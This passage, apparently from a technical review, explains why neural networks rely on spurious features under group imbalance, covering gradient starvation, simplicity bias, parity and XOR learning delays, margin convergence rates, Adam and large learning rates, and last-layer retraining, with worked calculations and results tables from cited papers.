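Each hidden neuron j applies a fixed function σ to a weighted sum of the inputs and contributes to the output with weight a_j. The usual σ is the *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

### Gradient starvation

Suppose that a network has learned the background but not the shape, on data with p = 0.9. Under logistic loss, the best it can do with the background alone is to give majority points a margin of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and minority points a margin of −2.2. A point with margin m pulls with strength 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.1 for the majority and 0.9 for the minority. Using the shape would raise every margin, so for the shape these pulls add up:

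0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Before training, every margin was zero and the average pull was 0.5. Learning the background has cut the gradient for the shape to 36% of its original size. In general, the remaining fraction is 4p(1 − p), which is 4% at p = 0.99. The minority points supply half of the remaining gradient, no matter how few there are.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect *gradient starvation*: frequent features keep a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. Their equations also show why it matters more in a network than in a linear classifier. For a single ReLU neuron trained on copies of one point x, with suitably balanced starting weights, the output u obeys

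du/dt = 2‖x‖ u / (1 + e^u)

The factor of u appears because each layer's gradient is proportional to the weights of the other layer. A feature that starts tiny grows very slowly at first, and a weaker gradient makes this slow start last longer. In the four-point problem, by contrast, w_inv grows at full speed from zero. The exact solution requires every class to consist of copies of a single point, or of points at right angles to one another, and no photographs meet this condition.

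*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defined the idea formally. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens under logistic loss with weight decay when two features of unequal strength are slightly coupled, meaning that the same examples contain both. The proof applies in the *neural tangent kernel* regime, where a network is so wide that its hidden weights barely change during training and its output is effectively linear in the weights. The features are then fixed from the start, so the theorem covers how a network weights features but not how it learns them.

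An experiment in the same paper doesn't have this restriction. A network with 500 hidden neurons learned a curved boundary between two interlocking classes of points. When a small shift made the classes separable by a straight line, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Adding a penalty on the squared output restored the curve, but longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam did not. Puli and colleagues later tested this method, called spectral decoupling, on photographs.

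### Simplicity bias

The preference that Shah and colleagues found using pictures of digits and vehicles is called *simplicity bias*. They measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of it. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is positive for cows and negative for camels, but two if it is 0 for camels and either −1 or +1 for cows.

They proved a theorem for data with one feature of each kind, both perfectly predictive, plus d − 2 coordinates of noise. After a constant number of gradient steps, a ReLU network with k hidden neurons has weights of about 2/√k on the simple feature. Its weights on the other feature are at most of order 1/(√(dk) log d), hardly different from their random starting values. The theorem uses the hinge loss, which normally reaches zero at a margin of 1. The weights on the simple feature already give every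 point a margin of about 1, so almost no gradient is left to change the weights on the other feature. Under logistic loss some gradient always remains, and the theorem doesn't cover its effect over a long training run.

Networks can rely on the simple feature even when it is less accurate than the complex ones. In another experiment, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of labels, while each of many complex features predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of test examples right, although they reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed that feature. With the simple feature present, training accuracy was above 98%, so the networks must have fitted many of the training points that it couldn't predict in a way that didn't generalize.

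All of this evidence comes from data built for the purpose. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attributed this to the lack of a general and rigorous definition of a feature, and proposed one for networks with a single hidden layer.

### How much easier is the spurious feature?

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses *parities* to vary how hard both features are to learn. The parity of k bits, each +1 or −1, is their product. Knowing all but one of the bits doesn't help predict the product, and parities quickly become harder to learn as k grows. The label is the parity of c core bits. The spurious feature is the parity of s other bits, and it agrees with the label with probability p. The input has n bits in total, including some irrelevant ones.

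At the start of training, some neurons receive a stronger gradient on the relevant bits than on the irrelevant ones. Leaving out the sign of the gradient, the differences are

spurious bit: (p − ½)(ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1})

core bit: ½(ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1})

Here ξ_k is the correlation between the majority vote of all n bits and the product of k of them. It shrinks by a factor of about √n for each extra bit, so the gap for a spurious bit is larger by a factor of roughly

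(2p − 1) n^((c − s)/2)

With n = 101, s = 2, c = 4 and p = 0.9, this is about 80. The factor 2p − 1 also tilts the first update in the four-point problem, but here it multiplies the advantage the spurious feature has from being simpler.

Once the network has learned the spurious parity as well as possible, the gradient for the core bits drops to 4p(1 − p) times what it would otherwise be. Qiu and colleagues prove this for a network made up of a part that has finished learning the spurious parity and a remainder that still outputs almost zero. An easier spurious feature makes this reduction happen earlier, but no larger. As a rough calculation, suppose that the core parity alone would take time T to learn, and that progress is proportional to the gradient. With p = 0.9, learning the core parity takes about 2.6T if the network finishes learning the spurious one at 0.1T, and 1.9T if it finishes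 at 0.5T. With p = 0.99, the times are 23T and 13T.

Experiments with networks of 100 hidden neurons showed the same pattern. Simpler spurious parities delayed learning of the core parity more, and even one nearly as complex as the core parity caused some delay. The strength of the spurious correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which training time rose steeply.

The networks also kept the spurious feature after learning the core one. To explain this, Qiu and colleagues write the output as a core part of size γ_c plus a spurious part of size γ_s. The loss is then the logistic loss of the four-point problem, with γ_c replacing w_inv and γ_s replacing B w_sp. As in that problem, the best γ_s falls only from 2u* to u* as γ_c grows without limit, where u* is half the log-odds of p. Qiu and colleagues say it goes to zero, but a limit of u* better fits their observation that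 the spurious part hardly shrinks.

The two stages are not always so distinct. With *staircase* functions, which a network can learn one term at a time, the core and spurious features developed together. Methods such as Just Train Twice rely on misclassified examples to identify the minority group, but in this case those examples identified it poorly.

Qiu and colleagues do not prove that training leads from one stage to the next. Each lemma assumes the state of the network at the start of its stage, and their proof that the network learns the spurious parity assumes it is trained one layer at a time.

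### From start to finish: XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar close this gap for the simplest case. The label depends on whether two bits differ (their *XOR*, or parity). A third bit agrees with the label with probability p, and the other d − 3 bits are noise. Both layers of a ReLU network train together by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples at each step.

The network initially learns the spurious bit faster because the push on its weight does not depend on that weight's size. For a neuron with output weight a, this initial push is about a(p − ½). The push towards the XOR direction is proportional to the neuron's existing component in that direction, which in a random start is only about 1/√d of the neuron's length θ.

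The proof divides training into three phases. The durations leave out constant factors, and η is the step size.

| Phase | Number of steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | In every neuron, the spurious weight takes the sign of the output weight |
| Ib | log log d / η | The spurious weights grow exponentially, and the network comes to predict from the spurious bit alone |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | The growth of the spurious weights levels off, and the gradient for XOR becomes exponentially small in the majority's margin |

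In phase Ib, the XOR part of the weights also grows exponentially, but it starts about √d times smaller. In phase II, the majority's margin is large enough to suppress this growth.

The main theorem covers the strongest correlations, where the minority's share 1 − p is much smaller than 1/log d (about 7% for a million bits). At the end of phase II, the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, for a large constant C. Without the spurious bit, the network would have learned XOR in about the same number of steps. The theorem therefore proves that the spurious bit delays learning XOR, but it doesn't show that the network would never learn it.

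The minority has to be rare because of the rule for the spurious weight in phase II. Each step changes it by roughly

η w_sp (p − 1/(1 + e^(−M)))

where M is now the average margin that the spurious bit gives the majority. The change turns negative once M exceeds ln(p/(1 − p)). With a larger minority, training reaches this point early and the spurious weight stops growing, which gives XOR a chance.

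For a fixed p, the simplified one-neuron model of LaBonte and Muthukumar gives the speed at which XOR catches up. Once the spurious part has settled at M = ln(p/(1 − p)), the XOR part grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p))

The factor 2p(1 − p) is the average pull left over after starvation. The logarithm is the square of the output weight, which the spurious feature has already enlarged. The XOR part overtakes the spurious part after a time of ln(√M/w₀)/R, where w₀ is its initial size. For w₀ = 0.001:

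| p | Gradient left, 4p(1 − p) | Growth rate R | Training time until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.040 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.999 | 0.0040 | 0.014 | 570 |

This delay grows a little more slowly than 1/(1 − p), much like the early period in which the four-point classifier gets the minority wrong. Both are far shorter than the 10⁴⁸ needed to bring the spurious ratio r down to 0.01, because overtaking only requires r to fall to 1.

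The simplified model may be too optimistic. In simulations with 100 bits and ten neurons, when the minority was large enough, several neurons learned XOR at around step 500 while the others kept the spurious feature. But the neurons that learned XOR had small spurious weights, so they would not have had the enlarged output weight that speeds up growth in the formula.

The main theorem's assumptions differ from ordinary training in several ways. Every step uses a fresh batch of many more than d examples, so the network can't memorise anything. All but the three relevant input bits are independent noise, and the minority's share must go to zero as d grows.

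### When does the spurious feature lead?

The condition of Fazla and Hashemi for very wide networks, which becomes B²(2p − 1) > 1 in the four-point problem, doesn't depend on a particular task. In its general form, the spurious feature leads at first if

β_s (2p − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and invariant features.

In the parity problem, the factor n^((c − s)/2) plays a role like that of β_s/β_c. A feature can lead because it is simpler, even if its signal is no larger. This is only an analogy, because the theorem assumes the neural tangent kernel regime and a specific data model in which the two features are cleanly separate. Fazla and Hashemi also don't specify the strengths of real features, so the condition can't predict which feature of a photograph will lead. The condition doesn't measure the delay either, because the early lead can be arbitrarily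 brief.

### How long until the network learns the core feature?

*Grokking* is a long delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, calculate its length for a model small enough to solve. The core feature is εy, a perfect but faint copy of the label. There are also d *nuisance features*, which are Gaussian noise unrelated to the label, and n training examples. The model is

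f(x) = u v (εy) + w · z

where z contains the nuisance features. The product of two weights, u and v, imitates a two-layer network. Training uses gradient flow on the squared loss.

The nuisance weights w move first. By chance, the noise correlates with the labels in any finite sample, and fitting it quickly explains about a fraction d/n of the squared error. The core feature has to learn from the rest. Without weight decay and with u = v at the start, its contribution θ = εuv then follows

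dθ/dt ≈ 2ε(1 − d/n) θ(1 − θ)

The factor 1 − d/n acts like 4p(1 − p) in the earlier calculation, as the fraction of the gradient that remains once other features have done their fitting. From a small start θ₀, reaching a level δ takes a time of about

ln[(1 − θ₀)δ / (θ₀(1 − δ))] / (2ε(1 − d/n))

In one of their experiments, n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01. A test accuracy of 95% requires θ ≈ 0.83, because θ has to outweigh the remaining noise. From θ₀ = 0.01, the formula gives a training time of about 3,100. Making θ₀ ten times smaller adds about 1,150. Without the nuisance features, θ would reach the same level in a tenth of the time.

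If d is just below n, the model still predicts poorly for a long time after it has learned most of the core feature, because the nuisance weights are so large that even a small remainder of them spoils its predictions. If d exceeds n, the nuisance features can fit every label by themselves. According to the paper's approximate analysis, the core feature gets no gradient once they have done so, and test accuracy stays near chance.

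The delay can occur without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents the model from ever reaching high test accuracy. With a penalty of λ/2 times the squared weights, θ settles at 1 − λ/(ε(1 − d/n)) instead of 1. In the example, test accuracy never reaches 95% if λ is above about 0.00017.

These bounds don't transfer directly to spurious correlations. The nuisance features are independent of the label, so they can predict it only through chance patterns in the training sample. The model is also given the core feature and only has to amplify it, whereas a real network has to find it. The squared loss has a finite target, so once the core feature is large, the remaining error shrinks exponentially instead of logarithmically.

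### Margins in networks

We partly know what happens after a *homogeneous* network has learned both features and fits every training point. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Two-layer ReLU networks without an output bias have this property, but bias terms in later layers generally break it.

*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021) restates the general result from earlier work. Once the logistic loss of such a network falls below (ln 2)/n, the network classifies every training point correctly. Under gradient flow, the loss then goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to one that meets the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker* (KKT) conditions for the largest margin.

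These conditions identify the maximum margin for a linear classifier, but a network may also satisfy them at points that don't maximise the margin. A network's margin is measured relative to the length of all its weights, so even maximising it doesn't necessarily put the boundary as far as possible from the data.

A stronger guarantee applies to the four-point problem. Lyu and colleagues study *Leaky ReLU* networks, in which negative sums shrink by a constant factor instead of becoming zero. They assume that the data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every point x, the data also contain −x with the opposite label. Cow on grass and camel on sand form such a pair, and so do cow on sand and camel on grass. If the starting weights are small enough and some regularity conditions hold, gradient flow on a network with k neurons converges to the maximum-margin linear classifier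 with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(k − 1)). On the four points, a network with ten neurons therefore reaches the invariant classifier with probability at least 99.8%.

The early part of the proof also matches the linear case. While the weights are small, every neuron turns towards the average of the training points, each multiplied by its label, or directly away from it. For the four points this average is (1, (2p − 1)B), which is also the direction of the linear classifier's first update from zero weights. One of the regularity conditions rules out training points at right angles to this average, which here means only that B²(2p − 1) must not equal 1.

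Lyu and colleagues show that the guarantee is fragile, since adding three points to any linearly separable dataset can make gradient flow settle on a classifier that doesn't have the largest margin. For the four points, these additions would be one cow with an extremely clear outline and no background, and two cows with faint outlines and very strong backgrounds of opposite sign. The network still converges to a classifier that uses only the shape, whereas the one with the largest margin has a curved boundary that depends on the background. Here the bias towards simple boundaries favours the invariant classifier, but the shape in this example is already a linear feature. If the shape is something like XOR, the data may not be linearly separable without the spurious feature, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will reach the invariant classifier.

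### A logarithmic rate with two neurons

The convergence theorem of Lyu and colleagues doesn't say how long any of this takes. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove a rate for a network with two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

The training data are just x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, and the loss is exponential. The best boundary is at zero, halfway between them. Once the network classifies both points correctly, each neuron eventually responds to only one of them. The boundary is then at

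x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂)

From that stage on, each neuron's weight and bias change by equal amounts. The numerator converges to (w₁ − b₁ + w₂ + b₂)/2, with the weights and biases taken at the start of the stage, while the denominator grows like ln t. The distance from the closest training point to the boundary therefore falls short of its maximum by an amount of order exactly 1/ln t, for almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5 and any fixed step size up to 0.5.

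Suppose, for instance, that training starts with w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1 and no biases. The boundary is already at zero, but gradient flow moves it:

| Training time t | Boundary x* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.14 |
| 10⁴ | 0.089 |
| 10⁶ | 0.063 |
| 10¹² | 0.034 |

Getting back to 0.01 takes until t ≈ 4 × 10⁴². The four-point problem has the same pattern when gradient descent starts from the invariant classifier.

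This starting point is not especially unlucky. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with a standard random initialisation, and 2,368 of them learned to classify both points. In about a tenth of those, the numerator's limit is at least as large as in the example.

In the four-point problem, the leftover comes from the unequal sizes of the groups, and training recreates it from any starting point. But with one point per class and no spurious feature, it comes from the starting weights, and a perfectly balanced start would avoid it. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, because they can contain such a pair of neurons. Their proof covers only this network, with fixed output weights and a single input.

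## What do experiments with neural networks show?

An imbalance in the number of training examples is enough on its own to make a neural network rely more on a spurious feature. It is harder to tell whether that reliance then fades logarithmically, as in the four-point problem. The benefits of Adam and large step sizes seem to have a different cause.

### Copying the majority

In many datasets the smaller group is also easier to separate, so a statistical skew comes with a geometric one. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the statistical skew by copying images, as they did with people in the obesity data. Their control dataset contains the same images both with spurious features that agree with the label and with spurious features that disagree. They added copies of the images whose features agree until these outnumbered the others by about 10 to 1, which created a statistical skew without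 changing the geometry.

They did this for two tasks. The ResNet in the second is a common type of convolutional network.

| | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 0 to 4 against 5 to 9 | ten kinds of object |
| Spurious feature | a second colour channel, all on or all off | coloured lines in ten patterns, one per class |
| Different images | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Control dataset | 60,000 | 50,000 |
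| Dataset with copies | 330,000 | 455,000 |
| Network | fully connected, three layers | ResNet with 20 layers |

Each digit appears twice in its control dataset, and each photograph appears ten times, once with each line pattern. Copying the photographs produces 410,000 matching pictures and 45,000 others, a ratio of 9.1 to 1, which is slightly less than the 10 to 1 stated in the paper.

Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks with the spurious feature at two strengths, 0.1 and 1. At test time they varied the strength, and also made the feature agree or disagree with every label. In both tasks, the networks trained on the copied data were less robust to these changes than the control networks. The paper shows the drops in accuracy in graphs, without giving numbers. In a similar task without copying, where half of the photographs had the matching lines, a ResNet's accuracy fell by roughly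 10% or more. Both skews could have contributed to that drop.

Both groups contain the same images, so neither clearer shapes in the minority nor a link between shape and background can explain the result. The minority is also no easier to memorise, since it has at least as many different pictures as the majority.

Other explanations remain possible. The CIFAR-10 control network wasn't fully robust even though its data had neither skew, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect causes specific to the way networks learn. The copied datasets are also 5.5 and 9.1 times as large as the controls, so the same number of passes takes proportionally more gradient steps, and Nagarajan and colleagues mention no correction for this. In the linear theory, extra steps reduce the spurious ratio r, so the comparison would understate the effect, but a network may behave differently.

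The experiment also compares networks only at the end of training. A logarithmically slow decay in reliance on the spurious feature and a starved gradient for the invariant feature would both make the network with the copied data less robust at that point. Telling them apart would require measuring this reliance repeatedly, long after the network fits its training data.

### Adam against SGD

If slow convergence were the main problem in networks, an optimiser such as Adam, whose steps don't shrink with the gradient, should help. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares Adam with SGD on six datasets with spurious correlations. The table gives the worst-group accuracy for five of them, with the spread over repeated runs. In the last dataset listed, a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle agrees with the label 95% of the time.

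| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 |
| Digits above vehicles | 0.8% ± 0.4 | 14.2% ± 3.2 |

The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are within the spread. The gains with BERT on the two text datasets are large. But on CivilComments Adam also raised the average over the groups from 73.0% to 83.7%, so SGD may have trained the model poorly. Vasudeva and colleagues also tried two step sizes for Adam and only one for SGD on the first four datasets.

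The sixth dataset is more informative, because there they searched for the best learning rate for each optimiser. The inputs are 50 bits. The label is a staircase function of eight of them, and one other bit agrees with it 90% of the time. After training, Vasudeva and colleagues fitted a new last layer to predict each feature from the hidden neurons, which tests how much information the network still holds about it. At comparable training losses, the predictions had these correlations with the true features:

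| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Spurious feature | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The training curves show that the network learned the spurious bit early with both SGD and Adam. With SGD, it gradually learned some of the invariant feature and kept the spurious one. With Adam, it soon lost most of the information about the spurious bit.

The SGD result resembles the four-point problem, where the spurious weight stays and the invariant one grows, but the Adam result doesn't. On the four points, sign descent, the simpler relative of Adam, also leaves the background's contribution near u*. It is faster than gradient descent, but r is about the same for both methods at the same loss. Speed alone therefore can't explain Adam's advantage at comparable losses.

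Another experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained networks to distinguish zeros with a red patch in the corner from ones and twos with a green patch. There was no minority group, so even the maximum-margin classifier would normally use the patch, and training for longer wouldn't help. When they swapped the colours at test time, a network trained with SGD got 66.6% right and one trained with Adam got 86%.

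Their own explanation is that Adam learns a wider range of features. They analyse a two-layer network on data where one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, one above and one below the horizontal axis. Under gradient flow, every neuron turns towards the horizontal axis, which gives a straight boundary. Sign descent moves both coordinates of a neuron's weights by the same amount, so the weaker vertical signal affects the weights as much as the horizontal one. Some neurons end up pointing diagonally, so the boundary bends around the clusters.

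The proof uses a linear loss, which gives every point equal weight in the gradient. The gradients therefore don't shrink as the margins grow, so the explanation doesn't involve logarithmic convergence. The proof also assumes unlimited data and fixed output weights. Its example has no spurious feature, so it explains why Adam might use more features but not why it would drop a spurious one.

### Large learning rates

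Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied the learning rate instead of the optimiser. In most experiments they kept the rate constant during training and trained until the network got every training example right. They then tested on data where the spurious feature carried no information about the label. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates.

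| Dataset | Network | Minority in training | Learning rates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 2.5% | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68% to 92% |
| Coloured digits | fully connected | 2.5% | 0.001 to 0.5 | 73% to 76% |
| Faint digit beside a bright one | ResNet-50 | 2.5% | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42% to 96% |
| Photograph with a digit | ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26% to 48% |
| Parity of bits | fully connected | 10% | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55% to 86% |

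Higher learning rates generally gave better results, up to the point where training became unstable. The effect can be very large, but its size depends on the network, as the two rows for coloured digits show. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged only from 41% to 48% in a transformer trained with a variant of Adam.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit of large steps to confident mistakes. Early in training, the network relies on the spurious feature and misclassifies the minority of examples where that feature points to the wrong label. Large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly, so the loss on these examples rises while the loss on the majority almost vanishes. The minority then dominates the gradient, as it would if those examples had been given more weight.

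The earlier example of a network that has learned only the background, with p = 0.9, illustrates this. The two groups' pulls on the background weight balance when the margins are 2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority. If a large step overshoots to 4.4 and −4.4, the majority's total pull drops to 0.011, while the minority's rises slightly to 0.099. The next steps therefore push the background weight back down. With small steps, the weight approaches the balance point without overshooting it.

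Test accuracy correlated very strongly with the minority's peak share of the loss during training, which supports this mechanism. In one network, Barsbey and colleagues also saw single large updates remove a neuron's reliance on the spurious feature. These observations don't prove that the confident mistakes cause the robustness.

A larger step covers more training time t, so r should be lower after the same number of steps, and slow convergence could explain the benefit instead. But in one set of runs on the coloured digits, Barsbey and colleagues continued training at every learning rate until the loss was below 0.00001. On the four points, all runs with moderate steps would have about the same r at that loss, whereas the networks still differed as before.

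The extra training hardly changed the test accuracy at either high or low learning rates. On the four points with a 2.5% minority, lowering the loss from 0.01 to 0.00001 would reduce r from 0.53 to 0.18. If the networks' errors came mainly from a slowly shrinking r, the test accuracy should have shown some improvement.

The timing of the benefit also differs. For a linear classifier, long steps help late in training and can do harm at the start. But in a test on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, Barsbey and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 at different times and found that using the higher rate for only the first 1,000 steps gave almost the full benefit.

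Puli and colleagues suggested that large learning rates help by making the margins more equal. Barsbey and colleagues checked this on two datasets and found the opposite. The average losses of the majority and the minority were closer together at the low learning rate.

Momentum and the L2 penalty also matter. On the coloured digits, a ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 68% to 91% as the momentum varied, and from 72% to 90% as the L2 penalty varied. This sensitivity to training settings also complicates the comparison between optimisers. For the digits above vehicles, Vasudeva and colleagues started SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the lowest value that Barsbey and colleagues tried for a ResNet-18, so a higher rate might have closed part of the gap to Adam.

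### Retraining the last layer

A network can do badly on a minority group even though its hidden neurons contain the information it needs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds with no minority examples. Its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey. That is close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

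They therefore kept the hidden layers and replaced the last layer with one trained on a small dataset with equal group sizes. Training the new layer is ordinary logistic regression on fixed features, with a penalty that removes irrelevant ones.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
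| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so some loss is expected when a classifier stops using a cue that usually works in that data.

All four networks had been pretrained on other data, which might have supplied the invariant features. But Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without pretraining, using pictures with a simple digit above a harder image. When the digit always agreed with the label, the networks got 0% accuracy on the worst group. With a new last layer, they still reached high accuracy if the harder image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a vehicle. So Shah and colleagues' finding that scrambling the vehicles hardly affected a network's answers shows that the network didn't use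 them, but doesn't rule out that it held information about them.

This fits the explanation that gradient descent makes the invariant weight grow faster than the spurious weight but doesn't remove the spurious weight. On the four points, retraining from zero with equal groups also gives a classifier that ignores the background. Qiu and colleagues found that retraining a network's last layer reduced the weights on spurious neurons relative to those on invariant-feature neurons. The benefit was greatest early in training, when r is also highest on the four points.

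These networks match the four-point case only partly. With the four points, r soon falls below 1 and the minority is classified correctly, but the networks still misclassified many minority examples at the end of training. A geometric skew could be responsible. Kirichenko and colleagues' method also reduces this skew, because it balances the groups by discarding majority examples.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether the theory could explain why last-layer retraining sometimes helps even when the held-out set is unbalanced. They suspected that the new layer was converging to a maximum-margin classifier that ignores the spurious feature. The evidence went against this, because convergence to the maximum margin was extremely slow and the smallest margin was a poor predictor of accuracy on the groups.

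Retraining didn't improve on the original network when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, but it helped a great deal when the held-out set's groups were closer to equal in size. The linear theory would predict both results for a last layer with a statistical skew.

Another option is to change the scale of the features. *Whitening* rescales and combines them so that the resulting features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) whiten a network's hidden features before fitting a linear classifier. This method requires no group labels. They argue that it helps because the maximum-margin classifier favours directions with high variance, and spurious features often have high variance.

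For the four points, whitening also removes the delay. In the original coordinates, it multiplies each update by the inverse of the covariance matrix. The first column of the covariance matrix is (1, (2p − 1)B), which is also the average that normally tilts the first update. Multiplying by the inverse therefore turns that update into (1, 0). All margins then stay equal and w_sp stays at zero. But if the minority's shapes are twice as clear as the majority's, whitening still leads to r = 0.5, as equal margins do.

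Holstege and colleagues prove a result for noisier data with more noise coordinates than training examples. With p = 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in both the invariant and the spurious feature, their formula gives a spurious ratio of about 0.02, however strong the spurious feature is. They also report better robustness on standard benchmarks.

None of these methods can recover information that the hidden layers have lost or mixed up. *Freeze then Train* (2022) argues that ordinary training learns the invariant features well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) combined CIFAR-10 photographs with digits that always matched the label. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, but a network trained without the spurious correlation reached 88%. The network trained with the digits could still tell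 vehicles from animals 97% of the time, so it had mostly lost the finer distinctions.

In other cases the information is there, but the same neurons carry both features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found such neurons among the most influential after retraining. In some pictures of skin lesions, the network still responded to coloured patches beside the lesion. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) traces part of the mixing to a standard step in convolutional networks that averages each feature over the whole image. The object and the spurious cue occupy different places before this step, but averaging combines them into the same numbers, and a new last layer can't fully separate them.
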